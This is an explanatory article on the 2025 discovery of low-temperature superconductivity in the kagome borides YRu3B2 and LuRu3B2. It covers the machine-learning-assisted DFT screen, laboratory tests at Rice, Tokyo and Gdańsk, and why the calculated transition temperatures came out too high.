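| By the energy from the learned potential M3GNet | 79,078 | 2.1% | 46.1% |
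| By ALIGNN, a network trained to predict the distance to the hull | 142,328 | 27.4% | 98.2% |

The potential's own energies were hardly better than chance at finding compounds on the hull, while the specialised network raised the yield more than thirtyfold. With a newer potential, 99.3 per cent of the selected structures lay within 100 millielectronvolts per atom of the hull. These figures measure only the network's agreement with DFT, not whether a chemist can make the compounds.

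Cavignac and colleagues also describe an optional last stage, in which another model estimates a property such as Tc before anyone runs the computationally demanding calculation. The news stories suggested this kind of machine learning, but the stage is missing from the account of the 1:3:2 screen.

### How much machine learning contributed

Most likely, a network sorted the 1:3:2 combinations by predicted stability, and DFT then checked the better ones. This was the group's usual method, and it would fit both the phrase "ML-accelerated" and Aalto's statement that machine learning narrowed down the possible combinations of elements. But neither Deng and colleagues nor Albu Mustaf and colleagues describe such a step for this family. They don't name a network or a cutoff, or say how many compounds it removed. The phrase "in all possible combinations" doesn't show whether a network was used,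 since a network scan also begins with all of them.

A scan without a learned model would also have been possible. Schmidt and colleagues estimated that one formula with three elements allows roughly 500,000 combinations, and considered this "still within reach of DFT calculations" if the crystals are symmetric and have few atoms per cell. The 1:3:2 structure meets both conditions, with six atoms in a highly symmetric hexagonal cell. Cavignac and colleagues also consider plain enumeration workable for compounds of up to three elements.

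Albu Mustaf and colleagues more or less concede this in their conclusion, where they write that the 1:3:2 family is "manageable with current computational methods" and that learned models become more valuable in larger searches, where calculating everything would take too much computation. Machine learning may well have saved a good deal of computer time, but the team could probably have found YRu3B2 without it.

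Learned models did contribute indirectly, by helping to add compounds to the hull. A compound looks more stable than it is if the database lacks the mixture it would decay into. Schmidt and colleagues' 2023 search alone increased the number of compounds on the known hull by 30 per cent. Stability tests against Alexandria have been stricter since then, even for families of compounds that no network had sorted.

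The networks were also less reliable for boron compounds, which matters because both new superconductors are borides. In a test on formulas that were rare in the training data, the 2021 network made its largest errors on boron compounds, averaging 258 millielectronvolts per atom. Retraining on more varied crystals reduced the average error to 181, still more than the kagome screen's 100-millielectronvolt margin. Using such a network once with a tight cutoff could easily have excluded YRu3B2. Retraining on a single family and using a wider cutoff both lower that risk. If the team did use a network, it presumably took such precautions.

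### The compound that the screen missed

The screen passed over LuRu3B2, so machine learning was not directly responsible for finding it, whatever its role in finding YRu3B2. Albu Mustaf and colleagues attribute the omission to the compound's weakly imaginary phonon modes.

The screen evidently covered lutetium, because the list of 1:3:2 candidates includes LuRh3B2, which is LuRu3B2 with rhodium in place of ruthenium, at a predicted 7.2 K. This makes the team's own explanation better than the alternative, that LuRu3B2 was absent from the database because it contains lutetium. It could have been absent for that reason because lutetium is one of four elements, along with europium, gadolinium and ytterbium, whose compounds often cause numerical trouble in Alexandria's DFT calculations. Schmidt and colleagues removed all four from their large 2023 search for this reason.

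In the vibration at fault, the lutetium atoms move sideways within their layer, in step across every unit cell. Screens normally calculate this vibration directly rather than interpolating it. The 2025 screen's rules required dropping, not just flagging, any compound for which this vibration had an imaginary frequency.

The calculated instability disappeared when Albu Mustaf and colleagues returned to the compound and increased the electronic smearing, a numerical setting that blurs the boundary between filled and empty electron states. They used the resulting stable spectrum to calculate the coupling, but left open the possibility that the real crystal distorts slightly when cold, breaking its threefold symmetry.

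Albu Mustaf and colleagues don't say what led them back to LuRu3B2. It would have been a natural choice for a chemist, because lutetium and yttrium both give up three electrons and form ions of similar size. Deng and colleagues also don't report how many of the 3,063 compounds they dropped because of imaginary frequencies, so readers can't estimate how many other real superconductors they may have rejected.

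## What did the laboratory tests show?

Emilia Morosan's group at Rice University made both compounds by arc melting, a common way of combining metals with very high melting points. The researchers weighed out yttrium or lutetium with ruthenium and boron in the proportions 1:3:2, all 99.99 per cent pure, and melted them together with an electric arc on a water-cooled copper plate. They worked in argon so that the hot metal did not react with air. Each sample lost hardly any weight, though they remelted it several times to mix it evenly. Arc melting gives a small lump of many tiny crystals pointing in different directions. The group had no single crystals, so it could not count the mobile electrons directly and had to assume three per formula unit.

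Powder X-ray diffraction then confirmed the crystal structure. Planes of atoms reflect X-rays strongly only at certain angles, which depend on the planes' spacing. The measured patterns matched the CeCo3B2 structure, with flat kagome layers of ruthenium about 3 ångströms (three ten-billionths of a metre) apart. One tiny extra peak in the LuRu3B2 pattern came from leftover ruthenium. Ruthenium also superconducts, but only below about 0.5 K, so it cannot explain a transition near 1 K.

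X-rays can miss small traces of an impurity, which is a risk in this chemical family. Lutetium, ruthenium and boron also form LuRuB2, which superconducts at up to 10 K, according to the University of California thesis *Superconductivity, magnetism and structural study of some new ternary transition metal borides*. In *Superconductivity and physical properties of strongly electron correlated compounds LanRu3n-1B2n*, Lei and Hosono (2013) saw the resistance of two lanthanum ruthenium borides dip at about 4 K, although neither compound superconducts at that temperature. They suspected traces of another compound, LaRu2, too small for X-rays to detect. A drop in resistance would therefore have proved little about the new samples, and Morosan's group ran three separate tests.

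### Magnetisation

The first test was for the Meissner effect, in which currents along the surface of a superconductor create a field that cancels the applied magnetic field inside it. The group applied a field of 0.5 millitesla, about ten times the Earth's, and compared the response with that of a perfect superconductor. This gave a superconducting fraction of close to 100 per cent for YRu3B2 and 90 per cent for LuRu3B2. In their abstract, Albu Mustaf and colleagues round both to "nearly 100%". The percentages are approximate because a sample distorts the field around it, and the correction for this depends on the sample's shape. The group treated its samples as nearly spherical. A perfectly superconducting sphere would give a reading of 150 per cent without the correction.

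The signal appeared at 0.70 K in YRu3B2 and 0.93 K in LuRu3B2. The group also raised the field at 0.4 K. YRu3B2 kept the field out completely up to 3.5 millitesla and LuRu3B2 up to 4.8. Above that, the field began to enter, but YRu3B2 remained partly superconducting up to 53 millitesla and LuRu3B2 up to 66, less than a twentieth of the field in an ordinary hospital scanner. Because the field enters gradually, both compounds are type-II superconductors, which let a field through in thin tubes before they lose superconductivity altogether.

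A sample with only a superconducting skin can still give a strong magnetic signal, because the skin can shield the ordinary metal inside. Heat capacity is a much more reliable test of whether the whole sample is superconducting.

### Heat capacity

The heat capacity is the amount of heat that warms a sample by one degree. In a metal this cold, it has a part from the electrons, proportional to the temperature, and a part from the lattice vibrations, proportional to its cube:

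C = γT + βT³

Based on the group's fitted values of γ and β, the lattice contributes less than 3 per cent as much as the electrons at the transition. The measured signal therefore comes almost entirely from the electrons, and all the electrons throughout the sample contribute to it.

Just below Tc, the superconducting gap changes rapidly with temperature, so warming the sample there takes extra heat to break pairs. The heat capacity therefore jumps at the transition. For a weakly coupled superconductor with the same gap for all its electrons, BCS theory predicts a jump of 1.43 times γTc, the electrons' heat capacity just above the transition. A superconducting skin that made up one per cent of the sample would produce only one per cent of this jump, about 0.014 times γTc, so a jump of nearly the full size means nearly the whole sample superconducts.

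Morosan's group cooled the samples to 0.06 K and found sharp jumps in specific heat at 0.81 K for YRu3B2 and 0.95 K for LuRu3B2. The team reports these as the critical temperatures in its abstract. The normalized jumps were 1.1 and 1.26, or 77 and 88 per cent of the theoretical value of 1.43.

Non-superconducting metal in the samples probably explains little of the shortfall. Such metal would have kept its electronic heat capacity down to the lowest temperature, but at 0.06 K the group found much less than γ remaining. In LuRu3B2, the remainder is harder to interpret because the heat capacity rose again at the lowest temperatures, which the group thinks was caused by the atomic nuclei. The yttrium sample also had the smaller jump despite its fuller magnetic signal, and non-superconducting metal would have produced the opposite pattern.

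Albu Mustaf and colleagues suggest two other causes. The boundaries between the small crystals may have disturbed the superconductivity, or the gap may differ between groups of electrons, with those that have a small gap contributing less to the jump. Lei and Hosono offered similar reasons for a jump of only 0.89 in the related boride La3Ru8B6, although their sample also contained a second compound.

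### Resistance

The resistance of both samples fell steadily on cooling, as in any metal, to about a seventh of its room-temperature value in YRu3B2 and a fifth in LuRu3B2. It then dropped to zero at about 0.84 K and 1.04 K, respectively. Only this test shows the zero resistance that makes superconductors useful, but it is the weakest of the three as evidence that a whole sample is superconducting, because one unbroken superconducting path is enough to bring the measured resistance to zero. This may also be why resistance gave the highest transition temperatures. If some parts of a sample have a slightly higher Tc, they can link up and carry the current before the bulk becomes superconducting.

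Magnetisation measurements gave the lowest values of Tc, which the team attributes to the applied field. A field does lower Tc, but the effect seems far too small to explain the gap. By the team's fitted curve for YRu3B2, half a millitesla should lower Tc by less than 0.01 K, while the magnetic and heat-capacity values differ by 0.11 K. A difference between the thermometers in the two instruments might explain part of the gap, or the two samples may not have been identical. The discrepancy doesn't cast doubt on the superconductivity itself, but the second decimal place of these temperatures is not very reliable.

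### The field that destroys superconductivity

One result doesn't fit the simple picture. A strong enough magnetic field, the upper critical field, destroys superconductivity at any temperature. It is zero at Tc and grows as the sample gets colder. The usual description, from Ginzburg–Landau theory, is

H(T) = H(0) · (1 − t²) / (1 + t²), where t = T/Tc

This curve levels off near absolute zero, and fitting it to the measurements gives a maximum field of 100 millitesla for YRu3B2 and 87 for LuRu3B2. But the measured values kept rising at the lowest temperatures, towards roughly 160 and 120 millitesla respectively.

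Albu Mustaf and colleagues list several possible reasons for the shape of the curve and leave the choice to later work. Different groups of electrons may have different gaps, each with its own response to a field. The paired state may take more than one quantity to describe. Or the material may be uneven or under internal strain, so that some regions stay superconducting in higher fields than others. Similar curves occur in quite different superconductors, including the uranium compounds UPt3 and UTe2, so the shape alone doesn't identify the cause.

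Uneven samples seem at least as likely an explanation as anything exotic. The heat-capacity measurements stopped at 80 millitesla, and the magnetisation of YRu3B2 and LuRu3B2 at 0.4 K had already vanished below that. Any points at higher fields must therefore come from resistance, and a few regions that stay superconducting at those fields could account for them. The case for several gaps has some support from the team's calculations, which give two very different gaps. But the team also estimates that electrons travel only about 18 nanometres between collisions in YRu3B2 and 5 in LuRu3B2, far less than the natural size of an electron pair. Frequent collisions tend to even out differences between gaps, though not in every material. Single crystals would help settle this because they have no boundaries between grains.

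### Two other laboratories

Two other groups found superconductivity in YRu3B2 at almost the same time as SuperC. Researchers at Gdańsk University of Technology and Princeton posted their preprint, *YRu3B2* (Winiarski, Walczak and colleagues, 2025), in early December 2025, days before SuperC released the first version of its own. A group based at the University of Tokyo followed with *Bulk superconductivity in the kagome metal YRu3B2* (Gaggl, Misawa and colleagues, 2025), dated 11 December. Neither group measured LuRu3B2.

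| | Rice, LuRu3B2 | Rice, YRu3B2 | Tokyo, YRu3B2 | Gdańsk, YRu3B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tc from heat capacity | 0.95 K | 0.81 K | 0.71 K | 0.63 K |
| Tc from resistance | 1.04 K (zero) | 0.84 K (zero) | 0.78 K (midpoint) | 0.7 K (midpoint) |
| Tc from magnetisation | 0.93 K | 0.70 K | 0.73 K | no test |
| Superconducting fraction | 90% | about 100% | about 100% | no test |
| Heat-capacity jump (theory: 1.43) | 1.26 | 1.1 | 1.30 | assumed to be 1.43 |
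| Resistance at room temperature ÷ resistance just above Tc | 5 | 6.8 | 6 | 10 |

The Tokyo result is the stronger independent check of the two, because the group ran all three tests on YRu3B2 and got a clear answer from each. The Tokyo group measured a heat-capacity jump of 1.30, while the Rice group measured a puzzlingly low 1.1. If the low value were a property of YRu3B2, the Tokyo group should have found it too, so something about the Rice sample is probably part of the cause.

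The Gdańsk group could not cool its sample far enough below the transition to see the whole jump in heat capacity. Winiarski and colleagues assumed the jump had the theoretical size of 1.43 and calculated the temperature at which it would fit their data. The result, 0.63 K, depends on this assumption, which their measurement cannot test. They also saw a large rise in heat capacity below 0.7 K, which a thin thread of superconductor could not have caused. Using McMillan's formula and the measured Tc, they estimated the electron-phonon coupling λ at 0.35 to 0.43, depending on the choice of μ*. The Rice group's estimates for its two compounds are a little over 0.4, so both groups call the coupling weak.

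The three values of Tc from heat capacity differ by almost 0.2 K, which is a lot for a superconductor with such a low Tc. Crystal defects alone don't explain the differences. A large drop in resistance on cooling usually means few defects, but the Gdańsk sample had the largest drop and the lowest Tc.

The samples may have differed slightly in composition. Boron tends to fly off when the arc first touches it, so the Gdańsk group first made a compound of yttrium and boron, kept only the lumps that had lost almost no weight, and then added the ruthenium. The Tokyo group melted ruthenium and boron first and added the yttrium afterwards, with a weight loss of less than 0.75 per cent. Boron makes up only about 5 per cent of the weight of YRu3B2, so if all the lost weight was boron, up to a seventh of the boron could have gone. The real loss was probably much smaller, because the Tokyo group's X-ray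 pattern showed no impurities, but weighing is a poor check on boron content.

Small changes in composition seem to matter. Winiarski and colleagues replaced 5 or 10 per cent of the yttrium with scandium, which has the same number of outer electrons, and found a Tc of 0.8 K, about the same as the Rice group's value for the pure compound. None of the three groups varied the boron content to see how much Tc would change.

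The magnetic measurements also differ. At 0.4 K, the Tokyo sample lost its superconductivity at 30 millitesla, compared with 53 for the Rice sample of the same compound. The Gdańsk group's fit to its resistance data implies about 56 at that temperature, close to the Rice value. Neither the Tokyo nor the Gdańsk group measured in the cold, high-field region where the Rice data depart from theory, so that anomaly has not been independently checked.

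Three laboratories made YRu3B2 separately and all found that it became superconducting between about 0.6 and 0.85 K, so there is little doubt that it is a superconductor. For LuRu3B2, the evidence comes only from the Rice group, although all three tests gave a clear result there too.

Albu Mustaf and colleagues acknowledge the two earlier preprints in a note at the end of their paper. In their introduction, they still call the work on YRu3B2 "the first successful experimental confirmation" of one of their predictions, which is hard to reconcile with that note. The Tokyo group had already shown that the compound superconducts throughout its volume.

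The other groups' reasons for choosing YRu3B2 also bear on the role of machine learning. The Gdańsk group was interested in the kagome lattice and in theoretical predictions, and cites a separate machine-learning study, by Nepal and Wang, that had predicted a Tc of about 2.1 K for this compound. Gaggl and colleagues started from chemistry, having worked out which 1:3:2 compounds should distort as they cool from high temperatures. They expected the ruthenium silicides to distort but not the borides, and they wanted a relative of LaRu3Si2 with an undistorted kagome lattice. They also knew that an earlier search had gone no lower than 1.2 K. They cite the theory of LaRu3Si2 by Deng and colleagues for its account of the coupling, not for its list of candidates, so an experienced group could evidently choose YRu3B2 without a screen.

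### How new are they?

Chemists had made both compounds decades earlier, but neither was known to be a superconductor. The entry for YRu3B2 in the Crystallography Open Database, a public collection of crystal structures, comes from *Superconducting and magnetic properties of new ternary borides*, by Johnston, Acker and colleagues (1980). That entry lists a repeating unit 5.481 ångströms wide, which is within about 0.2 per cent of all three recent measurements. The entry for LuRu3B2 comes from *Magnetic behavior and structural chemistry of RE Ru3 B2 borides*, by Hiebl, Uhl and colleagues (1980).

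Johnston and colleagues also cooled YRu3B2 to 1.2 K and found no superconductivity, according to Gaggl and colleagues. They found none in the borides of lanthanum and uranium either, but found that ThRu3B2, the thorium compound, superconducts at 1.6 to 1.8 K. Replacing half of its thorium with yttrium lowered this to 1.4 to 1.5 K. Pumped liquid helium cools a sample to about 1 K, and going much lower takes more elaborate equipment. The 1980 search stopped about 0.4 K above the temperature at which YRu3B2 becomes superconducting.

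*Superconductivity, magnetism, and intermediate-valence phenomena in rare earth transition metal borides*, also from the University of California, reports that another member of the family, the cerium compound CeRu3B2, superconducts at a lower temperature, below 0.68 K. Since the cerium and thorium compounds were already known to superconduct, it was reasonable to guess that the yttrium compound would too if cooled far enough.

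It is less clear whether anyone tested LuRu3B2 in those years. Hiebl and colleagues studied magnetism and crystal structure, and none of the three recent papers mentions an earlier search for superconductivity in the compound. A search that went no colder than 1.2 K would also have missed it.

SuperC's claim to priority is therefore strongest for LuRu3B2, which its screen had passed over. For YRu3B2, the consortium has a good claim to an early prediction, because Deng and colleagues published their list of candidates nine months before anyone reported the measurement. But they predicted a Tc of 6.8 K, which experimenters had ruled out 45 years earlier if the 1980 sample was sound.

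## Why were the predicted temperatures too high?

Two groups had published a calculated Tc for YRu3B2 before anyone observed it superconducting, and both values were too high. Deng and colleagues listed 6.8 K in their screen of the 1:3:2 family. *Machine-learning Guided Search for Phonon-mediated Superconductivity in Boron and Carbon Compounds* (Nepal and Wang, 2024) gave 2.12 K. *Superconductivity in YRu3B2 and LuRu3B2* (Albu Mustaf, Sajilesh and colleagues, 2025), the preprint that reported the measurements, includes a new calculation for YRu3B2 with finer settings and one for LuRu3B2, which the screen had missed.

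| Compound and calculation | λ | μ* | Predicted Tc | Predicted ÷ measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YRu3B2, screen of the 1:3:2 family | 0.74 | 0.10 | 6.8 K | 8.4 |
| YRu3B2, Nepal–Wang study, coarse grid | not listed | 0.16 | 3.7 K | 4.6 |
| YRu3B2, Nepal–Wang study, denser grid | not listed | 0.16 | 2.12 K | 2.6 |
| YRu3B2, recalculation in the preprint | 0.477 | 0.10 | 1.88 K | 2.3 |
| LuRu3B2, calculation in the preprint | 0.561 | 0.10 | 3.27 K | 3.4 |

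The last column uses the Rice group's heat-capacity values of 0.81 K and 0.95 K. The Gdańsk and Tokyo groups measured lower values for YRu3B2, 0.63 and 0.71 K, which would make the errors in its predictions larger. The three laboratories' results span only about 0.2 K, so differences between samples can't explain much of the error.

Nepal and Wang got the 2.12 K from an ordinary coupling calculation on a compound they had listed as a known non-superconductor. They later trained their machine-learning models on results of this kind. Winiarski and colleagues describe the number as the prediction of a machine-learning study, which is true of the study as a whole but not of the method that produced the number.

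The preprint's introduction swaps the two finer values, giving 3.37 K for YRu3B2 and 1.88 K for LuRu3B2. The section on the calculations agrees with the table, and the formula for Tc supports that version. Given the λ of each compound, the introduction's values would require an average phonon frequency of 336 K in YRu3B2 and 102 K in LuRu3B2, which is implausible for two such similar crystals. The table's values require 188 K and 177 K.

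### The formula with numbers in it

In the standard formula, Tc is ω_log / 1.2 times the exponential of −1.04 (1 + λ) / (λ − μ*(1 + 0.62 λ)). For YRu3B2, with λ = 0.477 and μ* = 0.10, the top of this fraction is 1.04 × 1.477 = 1.536 and the bottom is 0.477 − 0.10 × 1.296 = 0.347. Their ratio is 4.42, and the exponential of −4.42 is 0.012. Dividing by 1.2 makes Tc about one hundredth of ω_log, so a Tc of 1.88 K implies an ω_log of about 188 K.

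Raising μ* to 0.14 with everything else unchanged reduces the denominator to 0.296, which increases the ratio to 5.20 and lowers the exponential to 0.0055. Tc is then 0.87 K, close to the measured value. The team had assumed the value of μ*, and changing it by 0.04 cuts the predicted Tc by more than half. An error in λ has a similar effect. At the original μ*, a λ 10% lower gives 1.2 K and a λ 10% higher gives 2.7 K.

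Deng and colleagues list λ = 0.74 and ω_log = 165 K for YRu3B2, which give a Tc of 6.5 K in the same formula. (The listed 6.8 K probably includes a small correction that Allen and Dynes introduced for stronger coupling.) The screen's average frequency was lower than the later calculation implies, which on its own would have reduced Tc. The drop from 6.8 to 1.88 K therefore comes entirely from λ, which was 55 per cent larger in the screen.

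The errors left to explain are a factor of 3.6 between the screen and the finer calculation, and a factor of 2.3 between the finer calculation and the laboratory measurements.

### Coarse grids

Albu Mustaf and colleagues attribute the 6.8 K to the screen's coarse grids of momentum points. Deng and colleagues set the number of points at 1,500 divided by the number of atoms in the cell. This gives about 250 points for a 1:3:2 compound, or roughly six per side. They then filled in the electron states on a grid four times as dense, but calculated the vibrations on a grid with only half as many points per side as the original, or about three.

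The team started the recalculation with an 8 × 8 × 12 grid for the electrons and a 4 × 4 × 4 grid for the vibrations. It then used Wannier functions to interpolate the coupling onto grids with 32 points per side. These functions describe the electron states compactly enough to make the interpolation accurate.

Besides the grid, the energy range used to count states may also matter. Hardly any grid point falls exactly on the Fermi level, so programs count every state within a certain energy range of it. In the screen this range was about 0.4 electronvolts wide, while the vibrations that matter most in LaRu3Si2 have energies below 0.015 electronvolts. A range that wide can include a nearby peak in the density of states that contributes little to pairing. The quasi-flat band in this family often produces such a peak a little way from the Fermi level, so λ could easily come out too large.

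Nepal and Wang's test is cleaner because they changed only the electron grid. When they doubled the number of points in each direction, the predicted Tc of YRu3B2 fell from 3.7 to 2.12 K. They don't list λ for these two runs, but if ω_log was about 188 K, as in the later calculation, λ must have fallen from about 0.70 to 0.61. The first value is close to the screen's 0.74, so two groups working independently with coarse grids overestimated λ by similar amounts.

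The 2.12 K and the 1.88 K agree partly by luck, because Nepal and Wang assumed a much stronger repulsion (μ* = 0.16) than the other team did (μ* = 0.10). With μ* = 0.10, a λ of 0.61 would have given about 4.5 K.

The predicted temperatures for some other compounds in their study changed far more. The prediction for YB12 fell from 40.6 K to 1.67 K and that for AlB2 from 11.3 K to 0.3 K, and experimenters have not found either to superconduct. Some predictions had also been too low. The one for a layered compound of yttrium, carbon and iodine rose from 0.97 K to 5.29 K, closer to the measured 9.97 K.

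To catch such cases without much computation, Nepal and Wang looked at how fast Tc falls as the energy range around the Fermi level widens. If a compound's Tc fell faster than magnesium diboride's, they repeated the calculation on a denser grid. This reduced their average error over 113 known compounds from 3.18 to 2.21 K. YRu3B2 passed the test at the first attempt, but its calculated Tc dropped by more than two fifths on the denser grid. The test exposes false superconductors well, but it doesn't guarantee an accurate temperature. An average error of 2.21 K is tolerable when Tc is 20 K, but it is nearly three times the Tc of YRu3B2.

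Bercx and colleagues also found that a coarse grid can make estimates too low as well as too high. Of the 30 known compounds for which they computed the highest values, 22 had a higher Allen–Dynes estimate on the finer grid. The estimate for niobium diselenide rose from 5.8 to 16.4 K, although its measured value is 5.7 K. They ranked the compounds by final computed value, which favours those whose estimates rose, so the overall proportion is probably lower. Even so, scaling down all the results of a coarse screen would not correct them.

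For the ruthenium borides, though, the screen's predictions do seem to have been consistently too high. It gave 6.2 K for LaRu3B2, while the 1980 search that Gaggl and colleagues cite found no superconductivity down to 1.2 K in a sample slightly short of lanthanum. It gave 5.9 K for CeRu3B2, which superconducts only below 0.68 K, although cerium's magnetic tendencies may partly explain that gap. The prediction for LaIr3Ga2 was much closer, at 6.9 K against a measured 5.2 K. That compound has a λ of 1.10 in the screen, and at such strong coupling, errors in the formula's inputs change the predicted temperature far less.

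### A vibration that is too soft

In their conclusion, Albu Mustaf and colleagues blame the remaining discrepancy on vibrations that come out too slow in the calculation because the crystal is close to changing its structure. The effect follows from the relation

λ ∝ D⟨g²⟩ / ⟨ω²⟩

where D is the density of states at the Fermi level, g is the strength with which a vibration scatters electrons and ω is the vibration's frequency. Because the frequency enters as a square, halving it quadruples that vibration's contribution. Near an instability the calculated frequency of one vibration approaches zero, and λ can become very large for no physical reason.

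The calculation also treats the force on each atom as proportional to its displacement. This harmonic approximation works well for stiff vibrations but is often poor for very soft ones, in which the atoms move further.

LuRu3B2 has this problem in the sideways motion of its lutetium atoms. The team increased the electronic smearing to avoid an artificially large λ. The same technique worked reasonably well for Nepal and Wang on three known carbides. They calculated 14.5 K for Y2C3 (measured 18 K), 14.3 K for La2C3 (measured 13.4 K) and 12.05 K for Al2Mo3C (measured 9.2 K). But those three have a λ above 1.1, where a moderate error in λ has little effect on the calculated temperature.

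In LuRu3B2, the smearing may have removed only part of the problem. The two borides have nearly the same density of states, and the most important coupling between electrons and ruthenium vibrations differs by less than three per cent, yet λ is 18 per cent larger in LuRu3B2. Most of that difference presumably comes from the vibrations, most likely the soft motion of the lutetium atoms.

The explanation is less convincing for YRu3B2. Its calculated Tc is also more than twice the measured one, but Albu Mustaf and colleagues describe the soft motion only in the lutetium compound.

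### The repulsion between electrons

The researchers chose μ* by convention. Deng and colleagues used 0.10, as did Albu Mustaf and colleagues, while Bercx and colleagues used 0.13. With λ and ω_log fixed at the finer values, the choice has these effects:

| μ* | Tc of YRu3B2 | Tc of LuRu3B2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.88 K | 3.27 K |
| 0.13 | 1.08 K | 2.2 K |
| 0.15 | 0.68 K | 1.6 K |
| 0.17 | 0.39 K | 1.1 K |
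| Measured | 0.81 K | 0.95 K |

A value within the usual range would remove the whole discrepancy for YRu3B2, but not for LuRu3B2, where even 0.15 leaves the prediction about 70 per cent too high.

Albu Mustaf and colleagues report that matching the measurements requires a μ* of about 0.14 for the yttrium compound and 0.17 for the lutetium one, though the simple formula gives a value nearer 0.18 for the second. The team needed the measured Tc to find these numbers, so they have no predictive value. Leaving μ* at 0.10 and lowering λ to 0.40 and 0.42 would fit the two measurements just as well, so a higher μ* is not the only possible explanation.

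One way to test the fit is to apply the μ* that works for YRu3B2, 0.14, to LuRu3B2. The repulsion should be similar in both, since yttrium and lutetium contribute the same number of outer electrons and the density of states is the same. The formula then gives 1.9 K for LuRu3B2, twice the measured value. This suggests that the calculated λ of 0.561 is too large and that the higher μ* fitted to LuRu3B2 compensates for the error. Lowering λ to about 0.50 would bring the prediction down to the measured value.

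In the preprint, Albu Mustaf and colleagues also make a more favourable comparison, describing their calculated λ as close to the experimental estimates of 0.44 for YRu3B2 and 0.41 for LuRu3B2. These estimates are indirect. The team calculated them from the measured Tc with McMillan's formula, setting μ* to 0.13 instead of the 0.10 used in the predictions. The higher μ* removes much of the disagreement in Tc from the comparison.

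The experimental estimates also seem to use swapped Debye temperatures. The Debye temperature, which affects these estimates, is a measure of how stiff the lattice is, and the team derived it from the lattice part of the heat capacity. The preprint gives 284 K for YRu3B2 and 453 K for LuRu3B2, but the team's own heat-capacity data and formula give roughly the reverse, 418 K and 290 K. Winiarski and colleagues used 420 K for YRu3B2. With the Debye temperatures exchanged, the experimental λ becomes 0.41 for YRu3B2 and 0.45 for LuRu3B2. The lutetium compound then has the stronger coupling, as in the calculation, but the calculated values are still about 15 and 25 per cent too high.

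A more complete theory would probably not have helped. The Allen–Dynes formula averages the coupling over all electrons, but Albu Mustaf and colleagues also solved the Eliashberg equations, which treat different groups of electrons separately. They found a superconducting gap of about 0.8 millielectronvolts for the most strongly coupled group. A gap of that size would correspond to a Tc of about 5 K in a simple BCS superconductor. The relation is less exact when there are two gaps, but the implied Tc is probably still well above the measured one. Similarly, when Bercx and colleagues used this more detailed treatment, the predicted Tc rose for all 30 compounds in their list.

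### Why both borides fall below LaRu3Si2

The calculations gave the wrong temperatures, but they suggest a plausible reason why the borides superconduct at about 1 K and LaRu3Si2 at about 7 K. Albu Mustaf and colleagues computed the relevant quantities for all three compounds.

| Calculated quantity | YRu3B2 | LuRu3B2 | LaRu3Si2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the unit cell (ångströms) | 5.50 | 5.48 | 5.72 |
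| Spacing of the kagome layers (ångströms) | 3.03 | 3.01 | 3.58 |
| Density of states at the Fermi level (per electronvolt and spin) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| λ | 0.477 | 0.561 | 0.831 |

The borides have smaller atoms and therefore a smaller lattice. When ruthenium atoms are closer together, electrons hop between them more easily, which widens the energy bands. The quasi-flat band is about 0.3 electronvolts wide in LaRu3Si2 and 0.7 in the borides. Because its states are spread over a wider range in the borides, fewer lie at the Fermi level, and the total density of states there is a third lower than in LaRu3Si2.

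The vibrations are also faster, because boron is lighter than silicon and the shorter bonds are stiffer. Both changes lower λ. The coupling between the most important electrons and the most important ruthenium vibration is almost identical in the three compounds, so a weaker interaction between individual electrons and vibrations is not the cause.

By a rough calculation, the lower density of states alone would reduce λ from 0.831 to about 0.55. In YRu3B2, λ falls further, to 0.477, as expected if the vibrations are also stiffer. In LuRu3B2, λ is 0.561, so the stiffening seems to have made no difference, probably because the soft lutetium motion has raised λ here too.

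The comparison is approximate because real LaRu3Si2 is slightly distorted, though Deng and colleagues found that the distortion has little effect on the coupling. Experiments on a fourth compound, YRu3Si2, support the same conclusion. It has yttrium in place of the larger lanthanum and superconducts at 3.4 K, about half the Tc of LaRu3Si2.

### Was the prediction a success?

YRu3B2 does superconduct, as the screen had predicted, and that was the useful part of the result for someone deciding which compound to make. But whether a compound counts as a superconductor depends on the lowest temperature considered. Deng and colleagues counted a compound as a predicted superconductor if its calculated Tc was above 1 K, and Nepal and Wang used the same threshold, but both borides have a Tc below 1 K.

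The older measurements show how much this matters. Nepal and Wang entered the experimental Tc of YRu3B2 as zero, although the earlier search had stopped at 1.2 K, and counted their own prediction of 2.12 K as wrong. They acknowledged that some of their apparent failures might be due to the experiments. Bercx and colleagues counted six of the 76 compounds they checked as false positives because those six showed no superconductivity down to 2 K. YRu3B2 would also have counted as a false positive if it had been cooled only to 2 K.

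Even the improved predictions of 1.88 K and 2.12 K are above that 1.2 K limit, so anyone who took them literally would have thought experiment had already refuted them.

The finer calculations estimated Tc about as well as others of their kind. For the 30 known compounds listed by Bercx and colleagues, the fine-grid Allen–Dynes value is typically a little over twice the measured Tc. With their μ* of 0.13, the calculated Tc would be 1.3 times the measured value for YRu3B2 and 2.3 times for LuRu3B2. Even allowing for the list's bias towards overestimates, the errors for these borides are clearly not unusual.

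The screen's own estimate was much less accurate, and most of the other candidates have only this kind of estimate. Deng and colleagues predicted that 428 compounds would superconduct above 1 K, 370 of them at 5 K or below. The error surely varies between compounds, as LaIr3Ga2 shows. But if it were as large for these 370 as it was for YRu3B2, they would all superconduct only below about 0.6 K, if at all.

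## Do flat bands explain the superconductivity?

Aalto's press release attributes the superconductivity of both compounds to electrons in flat bands. The team's own calculations only weakly support this. The ruthenium electrons that would form a flat band in an ideal kagome lattice account for most of the pairing, but in the real borides their band is far from flat. Quantum geometry, which SuperC hopes to exploit, contributes almost nothing to the supercurrent.

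### How a kagome lattice traps an electron

Atoms so far apart that electrons cannot hop between them have flat bands, but these bands are of little interest. Aoki explains in *Flat bands in condensed-matter systems* (2025) that a kagome lattice has a flat band even though electrons hop between neighbouring atoms, because electron waves that reach an atom by different routes cancel each other.

A small example shows how. An electron's state gives each atom an amplitude, a number that can be positive or negative. Hopping passes t times that amplitude on to each neighbouring atom. Suppose the six atoms around one hexagon have the amplitudes +1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1 and all other atoms have zero. Each side of the hexagon is also a side of a triangle whose third atom lies outside. That outside atom has two neighbours on the hexagon, one with +1 and one with −1, so it receives

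t × (+1) + t × (−1) = 0

No other atoms outside the hexagon are neighbours of it, so the amplitude outside stays zero. An atom on the hexagon with amplitude +1 has two neighbours with amplitude −1, which together contribute −2t, or −2t times the atom's own amplitude. The pattern therefore keeps its shape, and the electron stays on the hexagon with an energy of exactly −2t, measured from its energy on an isolated atom. The same pattern fits every other hexagon in the layer at the same energy, and together these states make up the flat band.

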